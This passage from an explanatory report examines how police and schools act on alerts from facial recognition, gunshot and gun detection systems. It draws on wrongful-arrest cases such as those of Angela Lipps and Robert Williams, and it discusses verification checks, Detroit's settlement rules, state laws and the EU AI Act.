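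The officers had some reason to doubt Thompson's documents, since a picture of a passport on a phone is easier to fake than a passport, and a wanted man might well carry documents in another name. But they could also compare him with the watchlist photograph and ask about details that a forged document wouldn't cover. The more they discounted his documents because of the match, the harder it was for him to use any document to show that the match was false.

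When alerts are usually right, officers learn from experience to give denials little weight. A wrongly matched person makes the same denial as a wanted one, so the officer needs other evidence to tell them apart. A passport, a scar or a date of birth is far more useful for this than the person's manner. Thompson later challenged the force's policy in the High Court, which ruled for the police in April 2026.

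### A match that outranks a birth certificate

US immigration officers have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that photographs a person's face and searches for it in government databases. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had described the app to the committee. He said they called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and said an officer could ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner.

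If this account is accurate, it is the clearest example in these cases of an agency telling its officers to presume that a machine is correct. But it is one politician's summary of a briefing, and he opposes the way ICE uses the app. A written instruction, or records of officers who released people after seeing their documents, would be much stronger evidence.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, has said the app is lawful and uses a deliberately high matching threshold. In its reply, the department didn't say what an officer should do when a match and a document disagree, which was the congressman's complaint.

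Officers have good reason not to accept a birth certificate alone as proof of citizenship during a stop, since it usually has no photograph and can't prove that the person holding it is the person it names. But a face match can't prove citizenship either. It connects a face to a record, and the record may be out of date, as some of the watchlist entries in the London trial were. The system could correctly match someone who became a citizen after the government took the photograph and still show the wrong status.

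In an Oregon case, an immigration officer testified that two scans of the same woman had produced two different names, according to 404 Media. At least one of the names was wrong, so the scans were not "definitive" even about identity. An officer who had scanned her only once would have had no sign of a problem.

### From a lead to a warrant

During a street stop, someone can catch a wrong match by comparing two photographs. In a criminal investigation, a wrong match can lead to a warrant, which is then passed to officers who have never seen the match.

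In the spring of 2025, a woman used a false military identity card to withdraw other people's money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Facial recognition software used by police in neighbouring West Fargo suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, as a possible match. A Fargo detective compared the bank pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs, and wrote that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type and hair. Lipps then spent more than five months in custody.

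A judge issued a warrant, and US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July while she was looking after young children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Her lawyer there obtained bank records that showed her buying things in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve.

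As in the Osorio case in Kentucky, the detective's comparison was hardly independent evidence, because the software had picked Lipps because she looked like the suspect. Matching hair and body type add very little, since many women of Lipps's age share them.

The marshals had little reason to doubt the warrant, since Angela Lipps was the person it named. Her identity documents might have helped her in a street stop, but here they would only have confirmed that the marshals had the right person. The hearing in Tennessee was no better a safeguard, because a court deciding whether to send someone to another state generally checks whether the papers are in order and whether this is the person they name, not whether that person committed the crime.

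Only people in North Dakota could have stopped the process, and they had to act before July. A phone call to Lipps or a request for her bank records would probably have been enough. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later acknowledged errors in the investigation and said his department would no longer rely on results from West Fargo's system. He attributed part of the fault to the handover between the two forces, because Fargo's detectives believed West Fargo's police had done more checking than they had.

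### When the witness agrees with the software

Police often try to confirm a facial recognition lead by asking a witness to pick the suspect out of a set of photographs. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in November 2023. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a picture through its software, which gave a 93 per cent match to Robert Dillon, who lived on the other side of the state in the Fort Myers area. Two witnesses then chose Dillon's photograph, which seemed to confirm the match.

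Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The evidence would have looked stronger to investigators than in most such cases, because they had a high score and two people who had seen the man.

But the score and the witnesses were not independent. A photographic line-up usually contains one suspect and five "fillers", people who fit the same general description and whom the police know to be innocent. An innocent suspect found through, for example, a tip about his car should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. But an innocent suspect found through facial recognition is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, so the witness may pick him for the same reason the software did.

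The odds method from the gun detection example shows how much this matters. Let G be the chance that a witness picks the suspect if he is guilty, and I the chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent. Then:

odds of guilt after the pick = odds before the pick × G / I

Suppose, with invented numbers, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which raises a 50 per cent probability of guilt to about 86 per cent. If the innocent suspect is instead a close lookalike, whom witnesses pick 40 per cent of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability from 50 to 60 per cent.

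A detective who doesn't allow for this will think a weak lead has become a strong case. A second witness who picks the same lookalike also adds less than it seems, because both witnesses are responding to the same resemblance. The detective will overrate the evidence even more if they read the "93 per cent" similarity score as a probability of guilt.

The witness identification in Robert Williams's case was even weaker evidence. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop, after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a still from the security video. The person who picked him out of a set of six photographs worked for a security contractor. She had seen the theft only on the video, so she was comparing the same footage with another photograph of Williams.

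Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit three years later involved a real witness, the victim of a robbery and carjacking. He picked her from six photographs after a facial recognition search had produced her name. Her photograph was eight years old. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers came to her door, and nobody had described the woman involved in the crime as pregnant.

Detroit's police chief at the time, James White, blamed poor investigative work, not the software. He was partly right, because the software had supplied a name and a detective had turned it into a case. But a city should expect errors like the detective's when it gives detectives such a tool. The arresting officers could also see a sign that something was wrong, but they went ahead because they had a warrant.

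In the worst case, the facial recognition lead, the detective's comparison and the witness's identification in an application for such a warrant all rest on the same resemblance. A court might still count them as three separate reasons to suspect the same person.

### Why the cases give no error rate

In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight people in the United States, including Williams and Woodruff, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The known total is now higher because the cases of Dillon, Lipps and Osorio have since become public.

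The eight wrongful arrests don't show how often arrests after such matches are wrongful, because nobody has published a national count of those arrests. There is also no comparable count of people whom police wrongly arrested because a witness named them without help from software. Without both counts, these cases can't show that the machine made wrongful arrests more likely.

The known cases are also unusual. Kenwood became news because officers drew their guns on schoolboys and body cameras recorded it. If the principal had seen the cancellation, the alert would have been one of thousands that nobody outside the school system heard about. Lipps and Osorio could prove they had been in other states. Someone who lived a mile from the bank and spent the day home alone would have found it far harder to disprove the match, and might have accepted a plea bargain.

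Publicity can also distort the comparison with callers. Journalists may report a larger share of the wrongful stops that began with an AI system than of those that began with a nervous neighbour's call, because the AI cases make better stories. But police don't always reveal that they used software, as the Osorio case showed, and a defendant who never learns of it will blame the detective or the witness.

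## Checks before officers are sent

Police officers have answered burglar alarms for longer than any other machine-generated call, and most learned to expect to find nothing when they arrived. Police and alarm companies eventually found ways to check an alarm before officers were sent, and some of these checks could work for newer kinds of alert.

### Burglar alarms

Electric burglar alarms date from the 1850s, but they became a heavy burden on the police only in the late twentieth century, as ordinary homes and shops installed them. *False Burglar Alarms* (2007), Rana Sampson's guide for the US Justice Department, estimated that American police answered about 36 million alarm calls in 2002 and that between 94 and 98 per cent of such calls were false. Often the sensor had worked as designed, as when a motion detector picked up a cleaner, a dog or an owner who had forgotten the code.

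Many police departments gave burglar alarm calls a low priority, and officers responded slowly, so officers don't necessarily assume that a machine is right. But it was easier for them to learn to doubt burglar alarms than it would be with gunshot alerts. A locked door and an apologetic owner are clear signs of a false alarm, while an empty street after a gunshot alert is weak evidence either way.

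Officers also showed their doubt by arriving late, but not necessarily with more care. An officer who has been to the same warehouse fifty times without finding a burglar may walk in unprepared when there is one. Doubt may change little when an alert reports a gun, as the example of the officer at Kenwood High School who swore about "Omnilerts" suggests.

### Phoning first, or waiting for a witness

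Under enhanced call verification, the alarm company must make at least two phone calls before it asks for the police, usually one to the premises and one to the owner's mobile. The calls take a minute or two and are meant to catch alarms set off accidentally by people allowed in the building. Alarm industry groups say the calls cut requests for police by a third or more. That is plausible, since so many false alarms are accidents, but cities often introduced the calls along with permits and fines, so it is hard to tell how much the calls achieved by themselves.

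Verified response is a stricter rule under which police don't attend a burglar alarm until a guard, a witness, or live video or audio confirms that something is wrong. Salt Lake City adopted it in December 2000, and police dispatches to burglar alarms fell by about 90 per cent.

A fall of that size shows that the rule saved police time, but not that it screened out the right alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 alarms include 20 burglaries and that police attend only 100 of the alarms under the new rule. If all 20 burglaries are among those 100, the share of dispatches that are to burglaries rises from 2 to 20 per cent, and police still respond to every victim. If only five are, the share rises to 5 per cent and 15 victims get no immediate response. Dispatches fall by 90 per cent in both cases. To find out which happened, a city would have to count the unverified alarms that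 owners later reported as burglaries.

Dallas adopted verified response for businesses in 2006 and dropped it within two years, amid their complaints about burglary. The rule also shifts the work of checking alarms, and some of the danger, to whoever verifies them, often a private guard.

Verified response rules usually exempt panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off deliberately. Police who follow such a rule trust a shop assistant who presses a button more than a motion detector, whereas critics of newer alerts fear that police will trust the machine more than the person.

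### A score for each alarm

In 2023 the Monitoring Association, a trade body for American alarm monitoring companies, published AVS-01, a standard that gives each alarm a level based on the evidence behind it.

| Level | What the monitoring centre knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No police response is needed |
| 1 | An alarm has gone off, with little or no further information |
| 2 | A person is there, or very probably there, with unknown intentions |
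| 3 | There is a confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | There is a confirmed threat to life |

An alarm from a glass-break sensor with nothing to back it up would be level 1. If a camera then shows someone inside the closed shop, the alarm rises to level 2. If that person is forcing open the till, it rises to level 3. Each police department decides how to respond to each level.

The score gives the dispatcher some idea of how uncertain an alarm is, which the words "burglar alarm" alone don't. Scoring takes as long as an operator needs to look at the video or make the calls. There is little published evidence so far that it improves police responses, but a department could test it by recording how often officers find a crime after alarms at each level. If officers found crimes no more often after level 3 alarms than after level 1 alarms, the scores would be useless.

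Gun detection would need a different scale, one that grades the evidence for the gun. With a burglar alarm, the main doubt is whether anyone is there. A gun camera's image nearly always shows a person, and the doubt is about what they are holding. On the existing scale, a reviewer who mistook a crisp packet for a pistol would probably choose level 4. On a scale for guns, an alert from software alone would rank lowest, followed by one that a reviewer had approved from the same image, and then one that somebody at the school had confirmed by looking at the person. For gunshot alerts, the equivalent steps might be a sensor alone, a sensor and a caller, and a victim.

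### Reviewers who listen for gunshots

Until 2011, the company behind ShotSpotter let local dispatchers and police judge whether a sound was a gunshot. It then added its own reviewers to reduce false alerts. The guidance for reviewers became public through a Chicago murder case, according to the Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (2023). Reviewers listen to the recording, consider whether it has the rhythm of gunfire and check whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". The company aims to classify the sound and alert the police in under a minute.

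In 2021 the company said its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90 per cent of the time. It did not answer when the Associated Press later asked whether that was still true.

A high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as the low override rate for VioGén, the Spanish risk tool. The reversals matter more. Let v be the share of the software's decisions that reviewers reverse, and c the share of those reversals that are right. If the only possible answers are "gunfire" and "not gunfire", each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one, so:

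change in accuracy = v × (2c − 1)

If reviewers reverse 10 per cent of the machine's decisions and are right in nine out of ten reversals, they raise accuracy by eight percentage points. If they are right in half, accuracy does not change, and if they are right in only two out of ten, it falls by six points. The company's agreement figure is the same in all three cases.

To estimate c, the company could mix recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks into the reviewers' queue without telling them. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether the software and a reviewer together would do better than the software alone, and that the company should run tests to show it. In a 2022 study he worked on, a voice recognition system identified voices better than every human listener did. Gunshots aren't voices, but the result is a good reason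 not to assume that reviewers improve on the software.

The murder case against Michael Williams shows why it matters which way a reviewer changes a classification. The software had classified a sound as a firecracker with 98 per cent confidence, and a reviewer changed it to a gunshot. Prosecutors used the ShotSpotter data against Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. Critics can fairly cite this to show how much depends on one person's hearing. But somebody had shot Williams's passenger, so the reviewer may well have been right that the sound was a gunshot, though that would not show who fired.

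Since June 2022, reviewers have not seen the software's confidence level. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label easily swayed volunteers who were comparing faces, so hiding the confidence level probably makes the reviewers' judgement more independent. They still know that the software sent them the sound.

Another part of the guidance discourages caution. New York's police had asked the company to send only alerts with definite classifications, not those marked "probable gunfire". The guidance says this trains reviewers to be decisive. But a reviewer who is 60 per cent sure must then either send no alert or send one that sounds certain. Under AVS-01, a monitoring centre could convey that doubt by giving the alarm a lower level.

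### Reviewers who look for guns

Omnilert's gun alerts can go through two reviews. The company's monitoring staff look at alerts above a set threshold before passing them to school security (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). In Baltimore County, the school system's own safety staff then check them again.

The school's review seems to screen out most of the false alerts. At Kenwood, the company's reviewer approved the image, but the school's reviewers rejected it. Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. If the company's staff approved every alert that reached the schools, more than 99 per cent of those alerts did not need a police response.

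School staff also know things that a stranger at a monitoring centre doesn't, such as whether football practice has just finished or it is a dress-up day. But keeping someone with this knowledge available is expensive. At two minutes an alert, 12 alerts a day would take each reviewer only 24 minutes, but somebody still has to be ready at seven in the evening. One Maryland school district put the average cost of a full-time employee at $82,000, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). Staffing one position around the clock takes at least four such employees, or roughly $340,000 a year. In the same study, one district's camera software licence and subscription cost $2,000 to $5,000 a year, depending partly on the monitoring service. A school short of money will be tempted to rely on the company's reviewers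 alone.

VOLT AI, a competitor of Omnilert, planned a trial in three high schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, in March 2026. In The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, its founder, Dmitry Sokolowski, says that a person decides whether a threat is real before the alert goes to a school or a 911 centre, and that he doesn't believe an incident like Kenwood's would happen with his system. But a person at Omnilert had also approved the Kenwood image. If VOLT AI's alerts went straight to 911, they would bypass the kind of local reviewer who caught that mistake. The county's safety chief told parents that trained school staff would decide whether any response was needed, which is a better safeguard as long as VOLT AI doesn't start sending alerts directly to 911.

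Reviewers can also mistakenly dismiss a real gun. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. School reviewers see real guns even more rarely, but their miss rate may be much lower because the software marks where to look. Airport security staff face the same problem, so their scanners sometimes insert a fake weapon into the image of a bag to keep them attentive and measure how many they catch. Schools could do this with staged pictures, provided that those alerts could never leave the review system.

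### Cancelling an alert for everyone

When several people receive an alert, any cancellation needs to reach all of them. Omnilert says the cancellation at Kenwood did, but it arrived as a separate text message. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the principal later opened the original alert and sent a screenshot of it to the school's police officer. A screenshot doesn't update when an alert is cancelled. If she had forwarded a link to a page with "CANCELLED" across the picture, she and the officer would have had a much better chance of noticing the cancellation. Using a link would add no delay.

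Dispatchers need to see the cancellation too. The alarm industry can already do this through the Automated Secure Alarm Protocol, which the emergency communications association APCO developed with the Monitoring Association. It lets a monitoring centre send an alarm directly to a dispatch centre's computer, and the two centres can then exchange updates, including a request to cancel. An alert sent this way would keep a single record, but if someone phoned in a report without saying where it came from, dispatchers still couldn't match the cancellation to that call.

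New evidence should be enough to reopen a cancelled alert, but someone who has only the original picture should have to speak to whoever cancelled the alert before reopening it. The principal at Kenwood had only that picture. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but taken literally that would be dangerous, because reviewers may occasionally cancel a real threat. A teacher who sees a gun herself must be able to call the police whatever the system shows.

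The number of people who receive each alert also matters. The Maryland Center for School Safety explains that several people receive camera alerts so that a real gun isn't missed when one of them is absent. But each extra recipient could also act on a cancelled alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing an alert and a 1 per cent chance of acting on one after it is cancelled. With three recipients, there is a one in 1,000 chance that everyone misses the alert and a 3 per cent chance that someone wrongly acts on it. With 15, the number at Kenwood, a complete miss is almost impossible, but the first few recipients already provide nearly all of that protection, and the chance of a wrong action rises to 14 per cent.

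### Telling officers where the report came from

A dispatcher can add a source label in a few seconds. For a gun camera, it might read, "Camera software flagged possible handgun at 7.04. Company reviewer approved. School has not confirmed." An officer who reads this knows that nobody at the school has reported seeing a gun, a fact missing from a description such as "suspicious person with a weapon."

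The evidence that a label would change what officers do is indirect. Taylor's simulator experiment varied what the dispatch message claimed, not its source. The West Point cadets considered how well tested an adviser was, so some information about reliability may help. A label that mentions only "AI" could lead an officer who thinks software rarely makes mistakes to trust the alert more. Adding how many of the last hundred alerts were right would be more useful, if that figure exists.

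Officers should receive the image along with the label, because it is the one piece of evidence they can judge directly. Matthews reports that Omnilert's notifications can include video, an enlarged image and the alert's status. If the lawsuit's account of Kenwood is right, getting officers to look at the image is harder than supplying it. An officer driving alone at speed shouldn't study a photograph, so a dispatcher or a second officer could describe it over the radio, including any details that raise doubt.

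### What Baltimore County changed

After the incident at Kenwood, Baltimore County Public Schools said it would add reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety training. It also said administrators with concerns should speak directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The county police would remind officers based in schools of their after-hours procedures. By late November 2025, the school system had retrained all administrators and its police partners, according to The Baltimore Banner.

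Maryland's Inspector General for Education recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and train its executive staff and the county police twice a year. The school system said it would adopt all three recommendations. The Inspector General had found that the school system held only a few meetings about the alerts and gave no individual training.

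The 2010 review of complacency research found that instructions don't prevent automation bias. Training may help more here, because the principal's mistake was partly about procedure, which people can learn. But staff reminded of the procedure in August would have to remember it when an alarming picture arrives on a phone one evening in October. Moving staff to the app is more dependable if the app shows the cancellation on the alert itself.

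The published measures rely mainly on the schools to stop a cancelled alert. They don't require a police dispatcher to phone the school safety office before sending officers to a camera alert, as a burglar alarm company phones the owner. That call would have exposed the mistake at Kenwood regardless of what the principal had read. Julian Jones, a former fire chief and the county councilman who asked for the review, told The Banner that when something goes really badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". A check by the dispatcher would guard against several of them.

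### When a gun is real

Every check takes time, and a two-minute review could last as long as a real shooting. The FBI studied active shooter incidents in the United States from 2000 to 2013 and could establish the length of 63 of them. Of those, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 that ended within two.

This is a serious objection to making police wait for certainty, but a weaker one to having alerts reviewed first. Gun detection companies promise to spot a weapon before anyone fires it, and if they do, the two minutes may pass before the attack begins. Once shooting starts, people will call 911, and no sensible rule would hold officers back because a camera alert was still under review.

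The review at Kenwood took two minutes, but when the principal later raised the alarm, four minutes passed before officers were dispatched. If the gun had been real, a direct link from the safety office to the dispatcher could have saved more time than skipping the review.

Sending armed officers to every alert without review would also cause harm. At Engel's figure of 12 false positives a day, armed officers in Baltimore County would respond needlessly more than 2,000 times in a 180-day school year. Each response would carry some risk of an officer shooting a child, and officers might start to ignore the alerts, as they did with burglar alarms.

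Matching the response to how far the alert has been confirmed avoids some of this conflict. While the reviewers look at the image, the school could lock its outside doors and a dispatcher could warn the nearest patrol car. If the review takes longer than a minute or so, the car could set off, with instructions to stay out of the person's sight and wait for an update. If someone at the school confirmed the alert, or anyone reported shots, police would send the full armed response at once. Locking the doors has drawbacks, as when children in Florida hid after a clarinet set off an alert, but it is much easier to undo than a confrontation at gunpoint.

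Sending a patrol car before the review is finished works only if the dispatcher can still reach the officers to cancel. At Kenwood, the drive and the review each took about two minutes, so even a short delay in passing on the result could have meant that officers reached the boys before hearing it.

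## Checks before officers stop, search or arrest someone

An officer at the scene can see things that the camera, the company's reviewer and the dispatcher could not. This last check can be the strongest, provided the officer uses what they see before drawing a gun or reaching for handcuffs.

### Number plates

An officer behind a flagged car can make three checks before a high-risk stop.

1. Read the plate on the car and compare every character with the alert. This catches a camera's misreading, as in Denise Green's case in San Francisco.
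2. Compare the issuing state and the vehicle's type, make and colour with the database entry. This catches two vehicles with the same number, the mistake behind the stop of Brittney Gilliam's family.
3. Ask the dispatcher to confirm with the agency that entered the record that the vehicle is still wanted. This catches an entry that nobody removed after the owner got the car back.

The first two checks take seconds. The third can take longer, because agencies that share records through the FBI's National Crime Information Center have up to ten minutes to answer an urgent request. The officer can follow the car in the meantime. If that becomes impossible, the officer can still make an ordinary stop and talk to the driver at the window.

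Comparing the vehicle with the record is a much stronger check than looking at the same picture again. Suppose, for illustration, that one car in 50 has the make and colour in the database entry. Nearly every stolen car will pass the check, but only 2 per cent of wrongly flagged cars will, so a pass multiplies the odds that the alert is right by almost 50. In the gun detection example, where the reviewer had only the camera's image, the reviewer's confirmation multiplied the odds by 4.75.

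Virginia made part of this procedure law in July 2025. A plate reader alert there does not by itself justify a stop. The officer must either have separate grounds for suspicion or first confirm that the plate or the vehicle's identifying features match the database. This wording is weak because it lets officers check the plate alone. The officers who stopped Gilliam had the right number, so under this law they could have claimed to have confirmed the match while ignoring that the record listed a motorcycle.

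### Live facial recognition

Faces are harder to compare than number plates, so more of the checking has to happen in conversation. A careful team would:

1. finish adjudication before telling street officers to stop anyone and, if the person might disappear in the meantime, say "watch" instead of "stop";
2. compare the watchlist photograph with the person as well as with the camera image, looking for lasting features such as scars, moles and eye colour;
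3. ask for a name and date of birth without first revealing those on the watchlist, and look them up;
4. let the person go once the answers point to somebody else.

The first step would counter the "presumption to intervene" seen in London's early trial. The last two steps would have mattered most to Shaun Thompson. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the camera outside London Bridge station had matched him to a picture of his brother. Inforrm's *Live facial recognition* reports that the brother was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson.

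Brothers can look alike enough to mislead a careful officer as well as the software, so studying the photograph for longer might not have helped. Checking the date of birth, or asking a question that only one of the brothers could answer, probably would have.

British guidance sensibly has officers assess an alert before acting on it. According to a government letter published by UK Parliament, the officer first decides whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to approach the person, and then what else to do. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide for the public, also says the officer compares the two images before anything else happens.

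The approaching officer may be the only person who compares the face with the image the software matched it to. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, which follows the terminology of police forces and the College of Policing, assigns adjudication to the officer who would approach the person, with support from the system's operator "as needed". This officer has the best view of the face, but requiring two officers to agree would protect more of the people whom the software wrongly matched.

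Western Australia Police Force has the plainest rule: "An alert is not, by itself, grounds to arrest or exercise powers." Officers may still approach the person and ask who they are. They also consider the similarity score, which trainers in South Wales had told operators to ignore. According to the force's *Overt Live Facial Recognition (OLFR)*, the rule was part of its own guidance for a trial modelled mainly on London's. The force could therefore change the rule without a vote in parliament.

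London's Metropolitan Police expected to publish new versions of its documents by March 2026, but in November its website still said the existing ones were under review and remained in force. The force is also starting a six-month trial that lets front-line officers begin searches to help identify someone. Such a search could expose a mistaken live alert by returning a different name, but a matching name would add little, because the same resemblance may have produced both results.

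### The High Court's ruling on London's policy

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went to court over the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy of 11 September 2024. They argued that the policy left officers too free to decide where to use the technology, why, and against whom. They did not argue that the technology was always unlawful. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life, free expression or assembly needs a legal basis clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

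On 21 April 2026 two judges unanimously rejected the claim. The policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in security operations such as those at major events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also limits who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment.

Much of the argument concerned the hotspots, which police could choose partly through "operational experience". The claimants thought this phrase let officers follow their instincts. The judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, and called the arrangement "a far cry from the 'hunch' or 'professional intuition' of an individual officer". According to Inforrm, the force lays a grid of hexagons over London and treats a hexagon as a hotspot if it is in the top quarter for crime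 within its local command.

The judges decided almost nothing about how an officer should treat an alert. Police stopped Thompson more than six months before they adopted the new version of the policy, and his claim concerned only that version, so the judges didn't have to decide whether officers should have accepted his documents.

The judges left other questions open because the claimants hadn't raised or developed them. These include whether the force's use of the cameras is necessary and whether it discriminates against ethnic minorities. The judges accepted that police might have used one watchlist at two locations, but regarded that as a matter of how the force applied the policy. They also declined to speculate about permanent cameras, but Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* reports that the force will install them across the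 West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

The claimants plan to appeal, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026). One of the chambers' barristers acted for the police, but the chambers acknowledges that necessity and discrimination are likely to come up again. An appeal on the original grounds could change where police place the cameras and whom they use them to find, but would be less likely to change what officers do after an alert.

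### Detroit's rules for a match

Detroit has detailed rules for detectives who use facial recognition to identify an unknown suspect. The rules come from the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024).

An arrest, or a request for an arrest warrant, "must be supported by additional independent reliable evidence". A match and a witness's choice from a line-up are expressly not enough together. A detective also can't hold a photographic line-up based on the match alone. A supervisor must first confirm there is "an independent basis supported by reliable evidence" for thinking that the suspect committed the crime.

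Some of the other rules address what happened to Williams. A witness must now have seen the suspect in person, which would have excluded the security contractor who picked Williams out after watching a video. Police may search for a face only when investigating a violent crime or a serious home invasion, so a theft of watches from a shop would no longer qualify. The person who runs the line-up must not know which photograph shows the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that software was involved.

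The directive also discourages using "fillers" who look very like the suspect, including lookalikes found by facial recognition. This keeps the line-up from being impossible for an honest witness to judge. But it doesn't help a suspect who is an innocent lookalike, so the main protection is the requirement for independent evidence before the line-up.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, suggests testing whether evidence is independent by imagining the file without the match and asking what would still connect the person to the crime. This is a good test if it allows evidence that detectives found by following up the match. They may request a man's phone records only because software suggested him, but records that place his phone near the robbery are still independent evidence, because his resemblance to the robber has no effect on where his phone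 was.

The odds calculation from the Dillon case shows the difference. Suppose a suspect has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty after a match. In the earlier example, a witness who picked a close lookalike raised that to 60 per cent. Now suppose phone records would place a guilty suspect near the scene 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 2 per cent. Finding the phone there would multiply the odds of guilt by 40 and raise the probability to about 98 per cent. The same evidence would be much weaker against someone who lives next door to the scene.

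### What the warrant application has to reveal

In Detroit, two examiners and a supervisor must approve each facial recognition lead. The detective then needs written approval from two commanding officers before making an arrest or asking for a warrant, and must attach the facial recognition report to the warrant application. The report includes a warning that the result "is not to be considered a positive identification of any subject". A detective who followed these rules could not describe the technology only as "investigative tools", as the detective in the Osorio case did.

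The report must also give the date of the matched photograph and the number and dates of any other pictures of the same person in the database. If the database holds five recent photographs of a woman but the software picked out only one from eight years ago, its failure to pick out the recent ones is evidence against the match.

The report also warns that every result will be false if the real culprit has no photograph in the database. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of culprits are in it. Software that always found those culprits, but also returned a match in all the remaining searches, would be wrong in 40 per cent of searches.

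Prosecutors also receive the reports if they bring charges. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when facial recognition was used as evidence.

These rules have more force than most police policies. Violating the directive is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the settlement and Detroit may not weaken the new protections. The settlement also required an audit of earlier arrests and warrants that followed a match, back to February 2017, and required that prosecutors be told of any that lacked independent evidence.

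But only the parties can ask the court to enforce the agreement, so anyone Detroit police wrongly arrest in the future would have to file their own lawsuit. The police must give their civilian board weekly figures on searches, crimes and leads, but not on how many leads turned out to be wrong. Without that number, the board can't tell whether requiring extra signatures helps catch mistakes.

### State laws

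Several American states have passed weaker or different versions of the corroboration rule. Washington's statute, in force since 2021, bars police from using a facial recognition result as the only basis for probable cause. When the technology is involved in a high-impact decision, trained people with the authority to change that decision must also give it "meaningful human review." Colorado passed a similar law in 2022.

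A rule that a software match cannot be the "sole basis" for police action is easy to satisfy. A detective who looks at the matched photograph and agrees with the software could claim to have added a second basis, though that opinion is hardly independent. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2024, is better because it requires additional, independently obtained evidence.

Virginia's facial recognition law instead keeps a match out of the sworn statement used to establish probable cause for a warrant. This prevents the judge from giving the match any weight, but it also keeps the judge from learning that a witness may have picked a man whom software had selected as a lookalike. Detroit's combination is safer because the judge learns about the match and the police still need enough evidence without it.

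Courts don't necessarily exclude evidence when police break a state rule to get it. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that an arrest with probable cause can satisfy the Fourth Amendment even if state law forbade it. The effect of these statutes therefore depends partly on whether they carry their own penalties.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates live and retrospective facial recognition separately, and only some of its provisions on them apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, the category that covers these uses, from August 2026 to December 2027.

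| Provision | Main requirement for police | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a live match | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14 | Systems designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias; two people to confirm a match, with an exception | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority; no decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a retrospective match | From 2 December 2027 |

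Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people or suspects in listed serious crimes. Even under those exceptions, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match. An arrest clearly has such an effect, but a request to see someone's passport may not, so the rule may do little to protect a person who is wrongly stopped for five minutes.

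Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with suitable training and authority. Separate checks matter because an officer who has heard a colleague say "that's him" is no longer making a fresh judgement. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate. They could use this exception most readily where time is short, such as when a person is moving through a crowd.

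Under the same article, the people in charge of a system should remain aware that they may rely on it too much. This provision addresses automation bias most directly, but it is probably the weakest, because awareness alone doesn't give an officer any new facts about the person.

The AI Act's prohibition won't cover retrospective matches, the kind behind most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States, until December 2027. In the meantime, an older EU directive on police data restricts police decisions based solely on automated processing.

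### Can people do this checking?

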